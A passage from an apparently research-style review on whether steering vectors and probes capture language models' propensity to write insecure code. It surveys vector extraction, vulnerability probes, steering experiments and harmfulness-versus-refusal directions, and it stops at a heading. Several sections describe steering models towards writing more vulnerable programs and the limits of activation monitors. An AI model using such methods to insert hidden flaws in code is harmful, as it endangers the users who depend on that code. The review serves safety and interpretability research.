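The recipe also requires a model that can produce the trait on request. Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied it to 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, which are copies of the model saved at successive points in pretraining. Base models, which have had no training as assistants, don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex and had the model continue sentences about him, including one in which he finds his neighbour's lost wallet. Extraction first worked after about 0.22%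 of pretraining. Before that, the model's text was incoherent or did not express the trait. They treat 0.22% as a conservative estimate, since a representation of the trait could exist before the model can write well enough to express it.

Extracting a vector for insecure code is harder because the model must be able to write coherent programs both with and without a flaw, as instructed. A weak model that can only write unsafe queries has a high propensity for insecure code, but the recipe would give no vector for it because the negative set would be empty.

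Vectors from the base checkpoints also steered the finished chat model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Even the earliest ones had some effect, although their cosine similarity with the vector from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. Later training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers made the model harder to steer towards evil and sycophancy but did not erase the directions. Results for a second model, Apertus-8B, were broadly similar, except that "evil" vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on its chat version.

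A vector extracted from sentences about Alex changes how the assistant itself behaves. This is good evidence that the directions do more than register what a text contains, and the model seems to use related representations for characters it describes and for its own conduct. But a base model has no settled character. It continues text about kind and cruel people alike, and the recipe finds a representation of cruelty that the model can use to describe a cruel character or to behave like one. That the chat model still has this direction is no evidence that it is cruel. Similarly, a base model could learn a direction for the kind of code that appears in careless tutorials, and the chat model could keep that direction while rarely writing such code.

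### Repairs to the extraction

One way to keep differences in the code out of the vector is to use identical code under different instructions. Natarajan and colleagues did this with factual statements in their work on deception probes, and the same design can be used for code. The researcher inserts the same function as the answer under both the malicious and the secure instruction, and stops before the line that determines whether the query is safe. The two cases then can't differ in the flaw, the comments, the length of the answer or the subject of the question.

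The instruction remains, as it did in the deception probes. When Natarajan and colleagues repeated their analysis on Llama-3.3-70B, the choice of prompt pair still explained 71.0% of the variation in the probes' performance. They also note that follow-up work found such probes flagging fiction and role-play as deceptive, as we would expect if the probes partly detect a role. The repair may also remove some of the propensity. If the text stops before the model chooses between two queries, the activations will not include any state that forms only at that choice. If the text instead continues with a safe function under a malicious instruction, the activations may reflect the mismatch between the two.

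Paraphrasing the prompts can remove security words such as "attacker" and "exploit" from the instruction. The positive prompt might ask for a quick prototype whose users always type sensible input, and the negative one for code that copes with whatever people type. But the model may still represent the same idea, and the two prompts now also differ in haste. The signal may also become too weak, since the insecure prompts in the cryptography benchmark were roughly of this kind and hardly changed the rate of flaws.

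Pooling answers from several kinds of prompt should dilute whatever belongs to a single format. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues pooled the answers from their three formats, the combined vector raised the score for evil by 12.4 points on average, compared with 9.9 to 12.8 for the separate vectors, so it steered almost as strongly as the best of them. The prompts also don't need to contain an instruction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares seven prompt types, some of which use five worked examples. With insecure code, however, the examples would themselves put flaws in the context.

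A third repair is to build a vector $t$ from security talk alone and subtract it. For instance, $t$ could be the average activation over correct explanations of SQL injection minus the average over explanations of other programming topics. Removing the part of $v$ that lies along $t$ gives

$$v' = v - \frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert t \rVert^2}\, t$$

This correction removes security as a topic, and perhaps some of the recognition of flaws, but probably not the effect of being told to write one. Luikham similarly removed the direction for the setting (instructed or spontaneous) from the deception directions. The cosine similarity between the deception directions rose, which suggests that differences between the settings had hidden part of what the two kinds of deception share.

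This repair can fail if security talk itself affects propensity. In the toy model from the previous section, $v = (3, 1)$ has three units of content and one of propensity. Projecting out a pure content vector, $t = (1, 0)$, leaves $(0, 1)$, as intended. But if discussing flaws also makes the model somewhat more likely to write them, so that $t = (2, 1)$, the result is $(0.2, -0.4)$, and a model about to write a flaw would get a lower reading than one answering safely. If security talk instead makes the model more careful, with $t = (2, -1)$, the result is $(1, 2)$, which has the right sign for propensity but still contains content. Before using this repair, researchers would need to measure how often the model writes vulnerable code after a conversation about security.

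## What do models represent about vulnerable code that they only read?

Researchers can look for a vulnerability direction without having the model write any code. They give it functions that human developers wrote, each in a vulnerable version and a fixed one, and subtract the average activation over the fixed versions from the average over the vulnerable ones. A trait vector is calculated the same way, but here the model hasn't been instructed to write a flaw and has chosen none of the tokens. The same model reads both versions, so any difference in its activations has to come from the text. If the resulting direction is strong, an insecure-code vector could largely represent the content of vulnerabilities.

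### Ordering pairs and classifying single functions

Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, looked for this direction in eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters. Their main dataset has 1,618 pairs of C code from real security fixes. At each layer they computed this difference in means, $d_{\text{read}}$, and counted how often, in new pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along it than its fix. The vulnerable version did so in 87% to 88% of pairs from layer 3 to layer 23 (chance is 50%). The averages for groups of models were slightly lower, at 83% to 86%. The direction hardly changed between those layers (mean cosine 0.993), as we would expect if an early layer adds it to the residual stream and later layers leave it in place.

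The direction also carried over between kinds of flaw. When Melo and colleagues computed it from one family of flaws, such as memory errors, it correctly ordered an average of 83.9% of the pairs from other families, but only 70% to 75% for injection attacks. Not every model trained on vulnerable code develops such a signal. *X-LocVul* (2026) trained several classifiers to detect vulnerabilities, and they distinguished vulnerable functions from patched ones with 49.7% to 50.3% accuracy, which is chance.

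Results were much weaker for single functions. Melo and colleagues trained linear probes to label a function as vulnerable or secure without access to its counterpart, and measured them by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable function scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The linear probes peaked at 0.63 to 0.65, and a small neural network did no better.

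A direction can order pairs well and still classify single functions badly. Suppose three functions have these readings along it:

| Function | Fixed version | Vulnerable version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 11 |
| B | 20 | 21 |
| C | 30 | 31 |

The vulnerable version scores higher in all three pairs, so the direction orders 100% of them correctly. The AUROC compares every vulnerable version with every fixed one. Only six of those nine comparisons are correct, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. The vulnerable version of A, for example, scores far below the fixed versions of B and C. With ten functions spaced in the same way, the AUROC would be 0.55.

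In general, let $f_i$ be the reading of the fixed version of function $i$, and $f_i + \delta_i$ the reading of the vulnerable version. The pair is in the right order whenever $\delta_i > 0$. A comparison with the fixed version of another function $j$ comes out right only if

$$\delta_i > f_j - f_i$$

and this often fails when functions differ from one another by more than a flaw shifts them. If the readings follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.65 corresponds to a gap of about 0.54 standard deviations between the vulnerable and fixed averages. In the toy model of the insecure-code vector, the gap between the two groups of examples was 6.3 standard deviations.

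Much of the variation between functions presumably comes from what the code is for. Melo and colleagues trained probes on only vulnerable functions to tell one weakness class (a type of flaw, such as SQL injection) from another, and the average AUROC was about 0.91. The activations therefore show the kind of code the model is reading much more clearly than whether that code has a flaw.

Some functions also can't be classified without the surrounding code. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) gives the example of a function that uses a pointer without checking that it points to allocated memory. If every caller makes that check first, the program is safe. A dataset may still label the function as vulnerable, and a model couldn't reliably predict that label from the function alone.

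Averaging over tokens hides some of the signal too. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* notes that a flaw is often confined to a few tokens, such as a call to the unsafe C function `gets` instead of `fgets`, or a key that is too short. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) trained a probe that learns which tokens to weight more heavily, and its accuracy fell by 4.2 percentage points when they replaced the weighting with a plain average. Even with the weighting, the probe labelled only 58.9% to 60.0% of single C and C++ functions correctly. They used three recent open models, two with about 30 billion parameters and one larger, so the weak results are not limited to small or old models.

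A few familiar kinds of flaws in Python code seem easier to detect. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026), probes on five open models reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.85 for single functions. The functions covered four weakness classes, including SQL injection, and the test functions came from different projects than the training functions. These data are closer to those for the insecure-code vector, whose positive examples would probably contain many obvious flaws of a few kinds. Part of the difference may come from the method, because these probes used the highest activations in each function rather than the average.

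### A signal that the model's verdict does not follow

A model can give the same answer about vulnerable code and its fix even when its activations distinguish the two. Wiryadi tested activation probes on 147 real Python vulnerabilities, each of which developers had fixed by changing a single function. None belonged to the four weakness classes in the probes' training data. The probe scored the vulnerable function above its fix in 61% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. When Wiryadi asked the same models whether each function was vulnerable, they gave the same answer for both versions in 72% to 97% of cases.

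Part of this gap comes from comparing a score with a yes-or-no answer. A small difference in score is enough to rank two functions, but a yes-or-no answer changes only if their scores fall on opposite sides of a threshold. When Lbath and Amini used their probe to label each function as vulnerable or benign, it also gave both versions the same label in 75% to 77% of pairs.

A fairer comparison uses the probability the model assigns to "yes" rather than "no" before it writes its answer. By this measure, Wiryadi's models ranked the vulnerable function higher in 34% to 58% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. The probe did better for every model and prompt, but when the models reasoned step by step before answering, the probe's lead was statistically significant for only one of the five models.

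Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, found a larger gap between probes and models' answers in C and C++ code. On 1,000 pairs, linear probes on six open models ranked the vulnerable version higher in 81% to 82% of cases. The models' written verdicts did so in 50% to 57%, counting ties as half, and their probabilities of "yes" did so in 45% to 55%. Of 68 models in a wider set, 64 gave both versions the same answer more often than if they had judged each one independently. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the text shared by both versions determines the verdict.

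*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) treats a similar gap as proof that a model's hidden states hold richer information than its output. The comparison does show that the information can be extracted from the hidden states, but the probe has an advantage. It learned what the dataset counts as vulnerable from many labelled pairs, while the model has seen at most a few examples when it answers a question. The model may therefore represent that a check is missing without representing this as a vulnerability, and the probe may learn the connection from its training labels.

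The gap is a reason not to infer a model's behaviour from the existence of an insecure-code vector. Saying whether code is vulnerable is the behaviour closest to what the direction here represents, yet when researchers asked the model directly, its answers mostly did not follow the signal. Cichoń and Dmitruk note that they did not test whether the model uses the direction at all, which would require changing the activations along it.

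### Length, added code and missing checks

The signal may also have less to do with vulnerabilities than its name suggests. Security fixes usually add code, and in Cichoń and Dmitruk's data the fixed version was longer in 87.5% of pairs. Always calling the shorter version vulnerable would therefore outperform every probe they trained. To find out how much the probes depended on length, they split the pairs by difference in length and compared the probes with a baseline that uses only how often each name and symbol occurs in a function.

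| Pairs | Number of pairs | Probe accuracy across 67 models | Baseline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths within 5% of each other | 564 | 0.72–0.83 (median 0.78) | 0.64 |
| Lengths differ by 5% to 20% | 319 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.85 |
| Lengths differ by more than 20% | 117 | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| Fix removed code | 125 | 0.41–0.64 (median 0.55) | 0.45 |

The pairs in the last row also appear in the rows above. When the two versions were nearly equal in length, the probes' median accuracy was still 78%, well above the baseline, so they detected something besides length. But when the fix removed code, their accuracy fell almost to chance. A probe that detected the flaw itself should have done about as well on these pairs, because the vulnerable version contains the flaw whether the fix adds a line or deletes one.

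Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the direction tracks code that a patch adds. Typical additions are a bounds check, which confirms that an index lies inside an array, and a test for a null pointer. A probe that responds to these checks would rank the fixed version as safer when the fix adds one, but would have no added check to respond to when the fix deletes a dangerous call. The pairs with nearly equal lengths do not rule out this explanation, since adding one line to a 100-line function changes its length by about 1%.

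The score may also have dropped to 0.55 because the probes tend to label shorter code vulnerable, which lowers their score on these pairs, while detecting some flaws, which raises it. A probe that always labeled the shorter version vulnerable would have scored 0, because the vulnerable version is always the longer one here. Training a probe only on pairs of equal length could separate these explanations, but Cichoń and Dmitruk trained theirs on all the pairs.

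If the direction responds to protective code, that would also explain the contrast between pairs and single functions. A program that reads data from a network may need dozens of checks, while a function that adds two numbers may need none. The amount of checking can therefore help identify the safer of two versions of the same function, but it is little help in comparing unrelated functions. This is a conjecture, since Melo and colleagues did not test what their direction responds to.

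Length is a similar problem in their data. The vulnerable code was on average 20% longer than the fixed code, the reverse of the usual pattern. After they removed the effect of length from the activations, the peak AUROC for single functions stayed at 0.64 to 0.66. But they give no corrected figures for pairs, so length may still explain some of the 87% to 88%. They also acknowledge that the direction may track code changes in general, because every pair is code before and after an edit. Edits that tidy code without fixing a flaw would be a natural control, but the closest dataset they found has only 16 examples, in C++.

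In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) give more direct evidence that a model looks for protective code. They traced how the small model Gemma-2-2b classifies 472 C and C++ functions. They ranked its attention heads, which move information between tokens, by how differently they behaved on vulnerable and safe code. The top five all focused more sharply on safe code. The researchers infer that these heads detect safe patterns, such as bounds checks, and that the model classifies code as vulnerable when it finds none.

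Their other experiments fit this account poorly. If the model flags code whenever a safe pattern is missing, disabling a head that detects safe patterns should make it flag more code. But when they disabled one of the top five heads, the model recognised only 61.5% of the vulnerable functions it had previously classified correctly, and it still recognised 95.1% of the safe ones. Disabling 20 neurons that were more active on vulnerable code had a similar effect, cutting detection to 50.6%. So this model seems to use signs that a vulnerability is present, either in addition to missing safe patterns or instead of them.

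A classifier trained on simple features of code can detect vulnerabilities nearly as well as language models do. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, trained one on 23 counts and measures, such as the number of loops, pointer operations and `goto` statements. Its F1 score, which combines the share of vulnerabilities found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 20.3 out of 100. The best of five language models trained on the same data scored 20.7. Changing one of the measures in a piece of code also tended to shift the language models' predictions by a corresponding amount.

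Weissberg and colleagues conclude that the models work at a similarly shallow level. Those models learned from the dataset's labels, so the result may reflect what that training rewards more than what a general model represents on its own. The same concern applies to a probe or a difference in means, since both depend on someone's labels for which code is vulnerable.

### Consequences for an insecure-code vector

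The usual extraction recipe would probably make the problem of protective code worse, because the secure answers are likely to contain added input validation, length limits and error handling that the positive answers will mostly lack. The vector could then largely measure missing checks, and if so it would give a high reading to a short function that takes no outside input and has nothing to exploit. Testing the vector on simple, safe code would easily catch this error, because a scanner would find no flaw in such a function.

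The results for single functions suggest a different problem for monitoring. If a subtle flaw shifts the reading by about half a standard deviation, readings will vary between requests mostly because of the kind of code the user asked for. The toy model probably exaggerates the gap between reviewing flawed code and writing safe code for subtle flaws in real C programs, but it may be more accurate for an openly unsafe SQL query.

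A direction found in code that the model only reads also matters when the model writes, because a transformer computes the same activations for the same sequence of tokens whether it generated them or a user pasted them in. The extraction recipe relies on this when it runs finished answers through the model again. So if the model represents an unsafe query while reading it, the same representation will be present once the model has written that query in the same context, and the average will include it.

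This also means that a direction found by reading may capture more than the content of vulnerabilities. If recognising one flaw helps the model predict the next, activations on the vulnerable version may include a momentary inclination to write more flawed code. A high cosine between $d_{\text{read}}$ and the insecure-code vector could therefore mean either that the trait vector contains only content or that the model uses one representation both to recognise flaws and to produce them.

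None of these studies measures how often the models write vulnerable code, so they can't show whether either direction tracks propensity. Cichoń and Dmitruk's probes ranked between 76% and 83% of all pairs correctly in each of 67 models. Those models probably don't all write vulnerable code equally often, given how widely the seven models in the cryptography benchmark differed. A probe's accuracy depends on how clearly the difference between two texts shows in the activations, so it could be as high in a model that rarely writes a flaw as in one that often does.

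## Does steering with such a vector change how often a model writes vulnerable code?

Steering can change how often a model writes vulnerable code, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the kind of flaw. Effects in experiments so far range from nothing measurable to eliminating a flaw that the unsteered model wrote in 65% of its answers. These experiments do not use the persona recipe with its opposed instructions, and most try to make code safer. Their vectors point from vulnerable code towards secure code, so subtracting one corresponds to adding an insecure-code vector.

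*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that a model has such directions. The team trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions called features, on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million features. Some features responded both to code with security vulnerabilities and to abstract discussion of vulnerabilities. Amplifying features could also steer the model in line with their apparent meaning. But Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the existence of a feature, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. The same distinction applies to knowing about insecure code, being able to write it and actually writing it.

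### Steering towards and away from flaws

*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* gives the clearest test of both directions. Each of its multiple-choice prompts shows a secure and an insecure program in random order. The two sides of the subtraction differ only in the answer letter appended to the prompt, so the presence of a flaw cancels out, leaving the difference between picking the secure program and picking the insecure one. However, the researchers, not the model, supply the letter, so the vector could still represent the recognition that the chosen program is flawed.

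The researchers first tested whether the vector changed Llama-3.1-8B's choice between a secure and an insecure program. It had a strong effect only at layers 13 to 15 of 32, and it moved the model towards the insecure program more easily than towards the secure one. Then they had six models complete 91 programming tasks in C, C++ and Python, covering 34 weakness classes. They used a vector from 50 Python pairs and applied it at a single layer near the middle of each model. They used two scanners to check for vulnerabilities and unit tests to check whether each program worked. The table shows results with the vector subtracted, not used, and added. It gives the percentage of distinct, compilable programs that were secure and the percentage of all programs that passed their tests.

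| Model | Secure: subtracted | Secure: unsteered | Secure: added | Passed tests: subtracted | Passed tests: unsteered | Passed tests: added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62.6 | 62.6 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 52.9 | 53.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.1 | 65.2 | 66.5 | 76.4 | 75.9 | 78.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.6 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 73.0 | 73.2 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 56.4 | 63.8 | 70.7 | 80.6 | 80.3 | 84.4 |
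| CodeLlama 7B | 61.3 | 69.2 | 72.0 | 66.2 | 68.1 | 65.7 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 55.4 | 61.3 | 64.1 | 75.6 | 73.0 | 72.9 |

Subtracting the vector had almost no effect on the two Llama models. In the other four, it lowered the share of secure programs by 6 to 8 percentage points, while the share that passed their tests changed by −1.9 to +2.6 points. These four models wrote vulnerable programs more often without becoming noticeably worse at programming, which is the best evidence available that a security direction can affect the choice between a safe and an unsafe way of doing the same task.

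Steering towards insecure code was no longer easier when only programs that passed their tests were counted. Among these, subtracting the vector lowered the share of secure programs by an average of 2.7 points across the six models, and adding it raised the share by an average of 3.9 points.

The researchers also tried steering Llama 3.1 with five random vectors of the same length, which barely changed the share of secure programs (64.9%, compared with 65.2% without steering). But the real vector had little effect on Llama 3.1 either, so the control would have been more informative on DeepSeek-Coder, particularly for steering towards insecure code.

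In DeepSeek-Coder, the security vector may partly capture functional correctness. The researchers extracted a separate vector for correctness by planting bugs in working programs. Its cosine with the security vector was 0.02 in Llama 3.1 but 0.44 in DeepSeek-Coder. This overlap may be why adding the security vector also helped DeepSeek-Coder pass more tests. Subtracting it did not reduce the pass rate, however, so a general loss of correctness does not explain the extra vulnerabilities.

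Each of the 91 tasks leaves room for a particular flaw, and even without steering the models wrote vulnerable programs in about a third of cases. Developers' everyday requests leave room for such flaws less often, so steering would probably have a smaller effect on how often models write vulnerable code in response to them.

### Vectors from answers to the same request

*Security-by-Design* takes its pairs from a ready-made dataset, while *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* builds them from a model's own answers. It sampled ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of many programming requests that did not mention security, then paired safe answers with vulnerable answers to the same request. Both answers in a pair therefore share the same instruction and request, but the vector still includes the flaw itself.

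The researchers steered the model towards safe code on 274 new tasks, in one of two ways. The simpler way adds the vector to the residual stream at one layer. The other adds a separate vector to each of 32 or 64 attention heads, chosen by their influence on the code. To measure a head's influence, they set its output to zero and recorded how much this changed the model's preference for the safe answer over the vulnerable one. The table gives the percentage of programs in which a scanner found the flaw in question.

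| Weakness class | Unsteered | Layer, mean difference | Layer, probe direction | Heads, mean difference | Heads, with added correctness vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (a file name reaches outside its folder) | 32.9 | 28.6 | 32.9 | 27.1 | 30.0 |
| Cross-site scripting (a web page runs an attacker's script) | 54.9 | 23.5 | 27.5 | 17.6 | 3.9 |
| Code injection (the program runs user input as code) | 51.0 | 51.0 | 54.9 | 33.3 | 37.2 |
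| Missing certificate check (the program trusts any server) | 5.9 | 2.0 | 11.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Unsafe deserialization (loading data can run hidden code) | 64.7 | 39.2 | 58.8 | 19.6 | 0.0 |

In all five classes, the difference in means outperformed the direction that a linear probe had learned for telling safe answers from vulnerable ones. The comparison applied both directions at the same settings, so the probe's might have done better at another strength. Still, the result suggests that the direction that best detects a flaw isn't necessarily the best one for preventing it.

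How well a head distinguished safe from vulnerable code barely correlated with how much it influenced the model's preference. Steering the most discriminating heads changed the rate of flaws by only −5.9 to +1.4 points for path traversal, cross-site scripting and code injection. For deserialization, however, it reduced the rate to 23.5% and worked nearly as well as steering the influential heads.

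Steering the influential heads often broke the programs. On code injection tasks, the share of programs that GPT-4.1 judged correct fell from 25.5% to 9.8%. The researchers therefore added another vector, the average over safe programs that worked minus the average over safe programs that did not. With both vectors, no deserialization task produced a flaw, and the share of those programs that passed unit tests rose from 62.7% to 88.2%. For cross-site scripting, the pass rate fell from 86.3% to 78.4%, a small loss compared with the drop in flawed programs from 28 to 2 out of 51.

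These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the best settings using the same tasks on which they report the results. They also had the model pick its most likely token at every step. When they sampled tokens at random in proportion to their probability, as chat products usually do, steering with both vectors still cut cross-site scripting from 66.7% to 7.8%. But it reduced code injection only from 35.3% to 33.3%, and path traversal and missing certificate checks by 2 percentage points or less. The sampled results are a better measure of propensity because propensity is a probability.

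Adding a list of pitfalls to the prompt cut cross-site scripting flaws from 54.9% to 15.7%. When these warnings worked, they shifted the activations at the most influential head almost at right angles to the steering vector. If an instruction to write insecure code has a similar effect on activations, a vector from the persona recipe could differ greatly from one based on answers to the same request. However, a list of pitfalls is not a malicious instruction, and the measurement covered only one head per weakness class.

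### A changed choice, a new topic or broken code

A higher count of vulnerable programs can have three causes. The model may choose an unsafe method on an ordinary task, which is the change that matters for propensity. It may produce more content about security, such as a demonstration of an attack when the user wanted a login page. Or steering may have made it worse at programming in general.

In *Security-by-Design*, the researchers added three times the security vector to Llama 3.1 and asked what to consider when planning an event. The answer put more emphasis on a safe location and compliance with local regulations. This drift in topic was weaker at lower strengths, and one example doesn't show how common it is, but it suggests that the vector contains a general theme of safety, even though it came only from code examples. A vulnerability scanner would not detect such drift, so someone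 would also have to check whether each program did what the user asked.

Damage is harder to recognise because broken code can count as either secure or insecure. *Security-by-Design* also tested putting a request for secure code in a comment at the top of the file. For StarCoder2, this raised the share of secure programs from 61.3% to 81.7% but cut the share that passed their tests from 73.0% to 19.6%. Models often wrote only comments, which have no vulnerabilities but do nothing.

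*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* reports that one faulty way of computing its vectors reduced the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs that were secure from 76.8% to 6.3%. Success on HumanEval, a set of general programming exercises, also fell from 79.9% to 19.8%. Steering with the reversed vectors left only 4.6% of programs secure. A vector that makes code less secure in both directions is probably just damaging the model's general ability to write code, so steering in both directions is a useful check.

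The main results of that study only partly pass this check. Its researchers computed vectors for nine weakness classes from about 50 to 150 examples each, and tested Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. A linear probe checks the activations as the model writes, and the system adds the vector for a weakness class only when the probe detects a risk of that weakness. The correction also fades as the answer gets longer. With difference-in-means vectors, the 7B model's share of secure programs rose from 76.8% to 84.0%, while the 3B and 14B models gained less than 1 percentage point.

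Steering the 7B model towards insecure code barely worked. Subtracting the differences in means lowered the share of secure programs by 1.3 points, but subtracting the probes' directions raised it to 80.4%. The researchers suggest that the nine vectors partly cancelled each other when subtracted together. That could explain a weak effect, but it does not obviously explain why the share rose. Steering towards insecure code is also not strictly comparable with steering towards secure code, because the system applied the subtraction at every token without consulting the probes.

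This study tested whether code worked only on HumanEval, so it does not show that the more secure programs worked. The HumanEval exercises may seldom trigger the probes, which would leave the model nearly unsteered while it solved them. The researchers report that steering slightly improved HumanEval scores in most cases, and suggest that buggy code is also more likely to be vulnerable. If so, part of the effect on security may come from better programming in general. *Security-by-Design* and *Interpreting and Steering* provide stronger evidence on this point because they measured security and correctness on the same programs.

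An informal experiment on Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, had no such test. A SQL injection vector built from 22 pairs of prompts raised the number of completions judged safe from about 6 to 15 out of 18, but the judge was told to overlook syntax errors. At twice the strength, one completion became a database query with an endless series of conditions, which used safe placeholders throughout but could not have run.

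### Ceilings and uneven effects

How far steering can raise the rate of flaws depends on where the model starts. Zeng and colleagues sort their 53 traits into three classes, using a judge's score from 0 to 100 for how strongly the model shows the trait:

- A natural trait scores at least 70 without steering and gains at most 10 points from it.
- A steerable trait starts below 70 and gains at least 10.
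- An intractable trait starts below 70 and gains at most 10, or the recipe fails to produce a vector for it.

Qwen3-8B had 28 steerable traits, 24 natural ones and 1 intractable one. gpt-oss-20b had 18, 29 and 5, not counting "evil", for which the recipe produced no vector. None of the 53 traits concerns the security of code, but the same limits would apply to one that did. Claude Sonnet 4.5's neutral rate on the cryptography benchmark was 90.2%, so steering could raise it by at most 9.8 points, and insecure code could never count as steerable for that model on those tasks.

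A simple calculation shows why gains in percentage points are misleading even away from the limits. Suppose steering adds a constant $k$ to the log-odds of a flaw, changing its probability from $p$ to $p'$:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + k$$

With $k = 1$, a rate of 5% rises to 12.5%, a rate of 50% to 73.1%, and a rate of 90% to 96.1%. The steering is equally strong in all three cases, but the gains are 7.5, 23.1 and 6.1 percentage points. Steering towards safe code likewise can't lower an already low rate by much. Only 3 of the 51 programs in the certificate tests had the flaw to begin with.

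A safety-trained model may refuse to write a vulnerability on request, as gpt-oss-20b refused to produce evil answers, but still write vulnerabilities by accident when asked for a login page. Its insecure-code trait would be intractable by Zeng and colleagues' definition, even though its propensity to write insecure code could be high.

Steering also affects some answers far more than others. Zeng and colleagues took an "evil" vector from a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-20b and added it to the original model. At the best setting, the answers scored 61.6 for evil on average, with a standard deviation of 44.4. The largest possible standard deviation for scores between 0 and 100 with that average is

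$$\sqrt{61.6 \times (100 - 61.6)} \approx 48.6$$

and it would occur only if every answer scored either 0 or 100. The actual spread is close to this, so most answers must have been either very evil or hardly evil at all. Zeng and colleagues found that the model sometimes noticed in its reasoning that it was heading towards harmful content and then refused.

The average rate of vulnerable code can hide changes in opposite directions. If steering adds a flaw to the answers for ten tasks and removes one from the answers for eight others, the total rises by only two. Researchers could detect this by sampling each task many times with and without steering and comparing the rates for each task. The comparison would also help show what the vector represents, because a vector specific to SQL injection should change the answers to database tasks but not to other tasks.

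The results in *Interpreting and Steering* give some reason to expect such narrow effects. The paper classified how the safe program in each pair differed from the vulnerable one. In 71% of the deserialization pairs, the safe program replaced a dangerous function with a safe one, usually in much the same way, and steering worked very well. For path traversal, most pairs had no clear single type of fix, and steering did little. Code injection only partly fits this pattern. Most of its pairs also replaced a function, but steering worked less well than for deserialization, which the paper attributes to more varied replacements.

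Five weakness classes are too few to establish a pattern, but a vector that works best when its examples all share one repair may be promoting that repair rather than secure coding in general. Such a vector would lower the rate of one flaw in the model's code and still be a poor measure of the model's overall propensity to write insecure code.

### What a failed steering test would show

A failed steering test is weak evidence against a vector, because steering can fail for reasons unrelated to what the vector represents. Steering a whole layer left the rate of code injection at 51.0%, but steering selected heads with vectors from the same pairs reduced it to 33.3%, so the failure at the layer came from where and how the researchers applied the vector. In Llama 3.1, the security vector had an insignificant effect on the model's choices in early and late layers. The steering strength may also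 be wrong, the model may be near a ceiling, or the test may be too small. With 70 tasks, the drop in path traversal from 32.9% to 28.6% is a difference of three programs.

A failure to change how often a model writes vulnerable code would be more informative if the same vector clearly changed something else. Suppose an insecure-code vector made a model more likely to describe other people's code as vulnerable, but left its own rate of writing vulnerabilities unchanged at every layer and reasonable steering strength. If that rate was low enough to rise substantially, this would suggest that the vector represents recognizing vulnerabilities and has little influence on writing them.

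Even if steering with the vector does not change how often the model writes vulnerable code, the vector could still be a good measure of propensity. The internal state that makes a flaw more likely might affect the code and, separately, shift the model's activations along the vector. Steering would change only those activations and leave the code unaffected, just as warming a thermometer does not warm the room. Without steering, the activations along the vector could still predict what the model was about to write.

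## Have detecting a behaviour and producing it been told apart for other traits?

Researchers have separated detection from production most clearly for refusal. A chat model's recognition that a request is harmful and its tendency to refuse lie along different directions, and steering along one can have the opposite effect to steering along the other. The evidence from other traits is weaker, partly because some of it compares directions built in such different ways that they were unlikely to match closely in any case.

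### Harmfulness and refusal

A model usually refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so the difference between its average activations on the two is a vector that could represent either harmfulness or refusal. The insecure-code vector is ambiguous in the same way. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by using harmful requests that models answered and harmless requests, containing an alarming word, that models refused. Llama 3, for instance, would not explain how to "strangle" options, which is a trading strategy.

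The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that the chat format inserts before the model's reply. The model has processed the entire request by either token, but it refuses less often when the markers are missing. Without them, the share of harmful requests refused fell from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B, and by about 15 percentage points in Llama 2 7B and 17 in Qwen2 7B.

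At each position, Zhao and colleagues computed the average activation $\mu_{RH}$ over harmful requests that the model refused and the average $\mu_{AH}$ over harmless requests that it answered. They then scored the activation $h$ of a new request by which average it resembled more:

$$s = \cos(h, \mu_{RH}) - \cos(h, \mu_{AH})$$

The two averages differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so ordinary requests can't show which of these the score reflects. The mismatched requests can:

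| Request | At the end of the request, resembles | At the end of the prompt, resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answers | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless, but the model refuses | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

Activations at the end of the request group by what the user asked for, which is content, while those at the end of the prompt group by what the model is about to do, which is much closer to propensity. All three models showed this pattern, although the grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers in Llama 2. *HARC* (2026) reports the same structure in five model families and finds that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

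### The reply-inversion task

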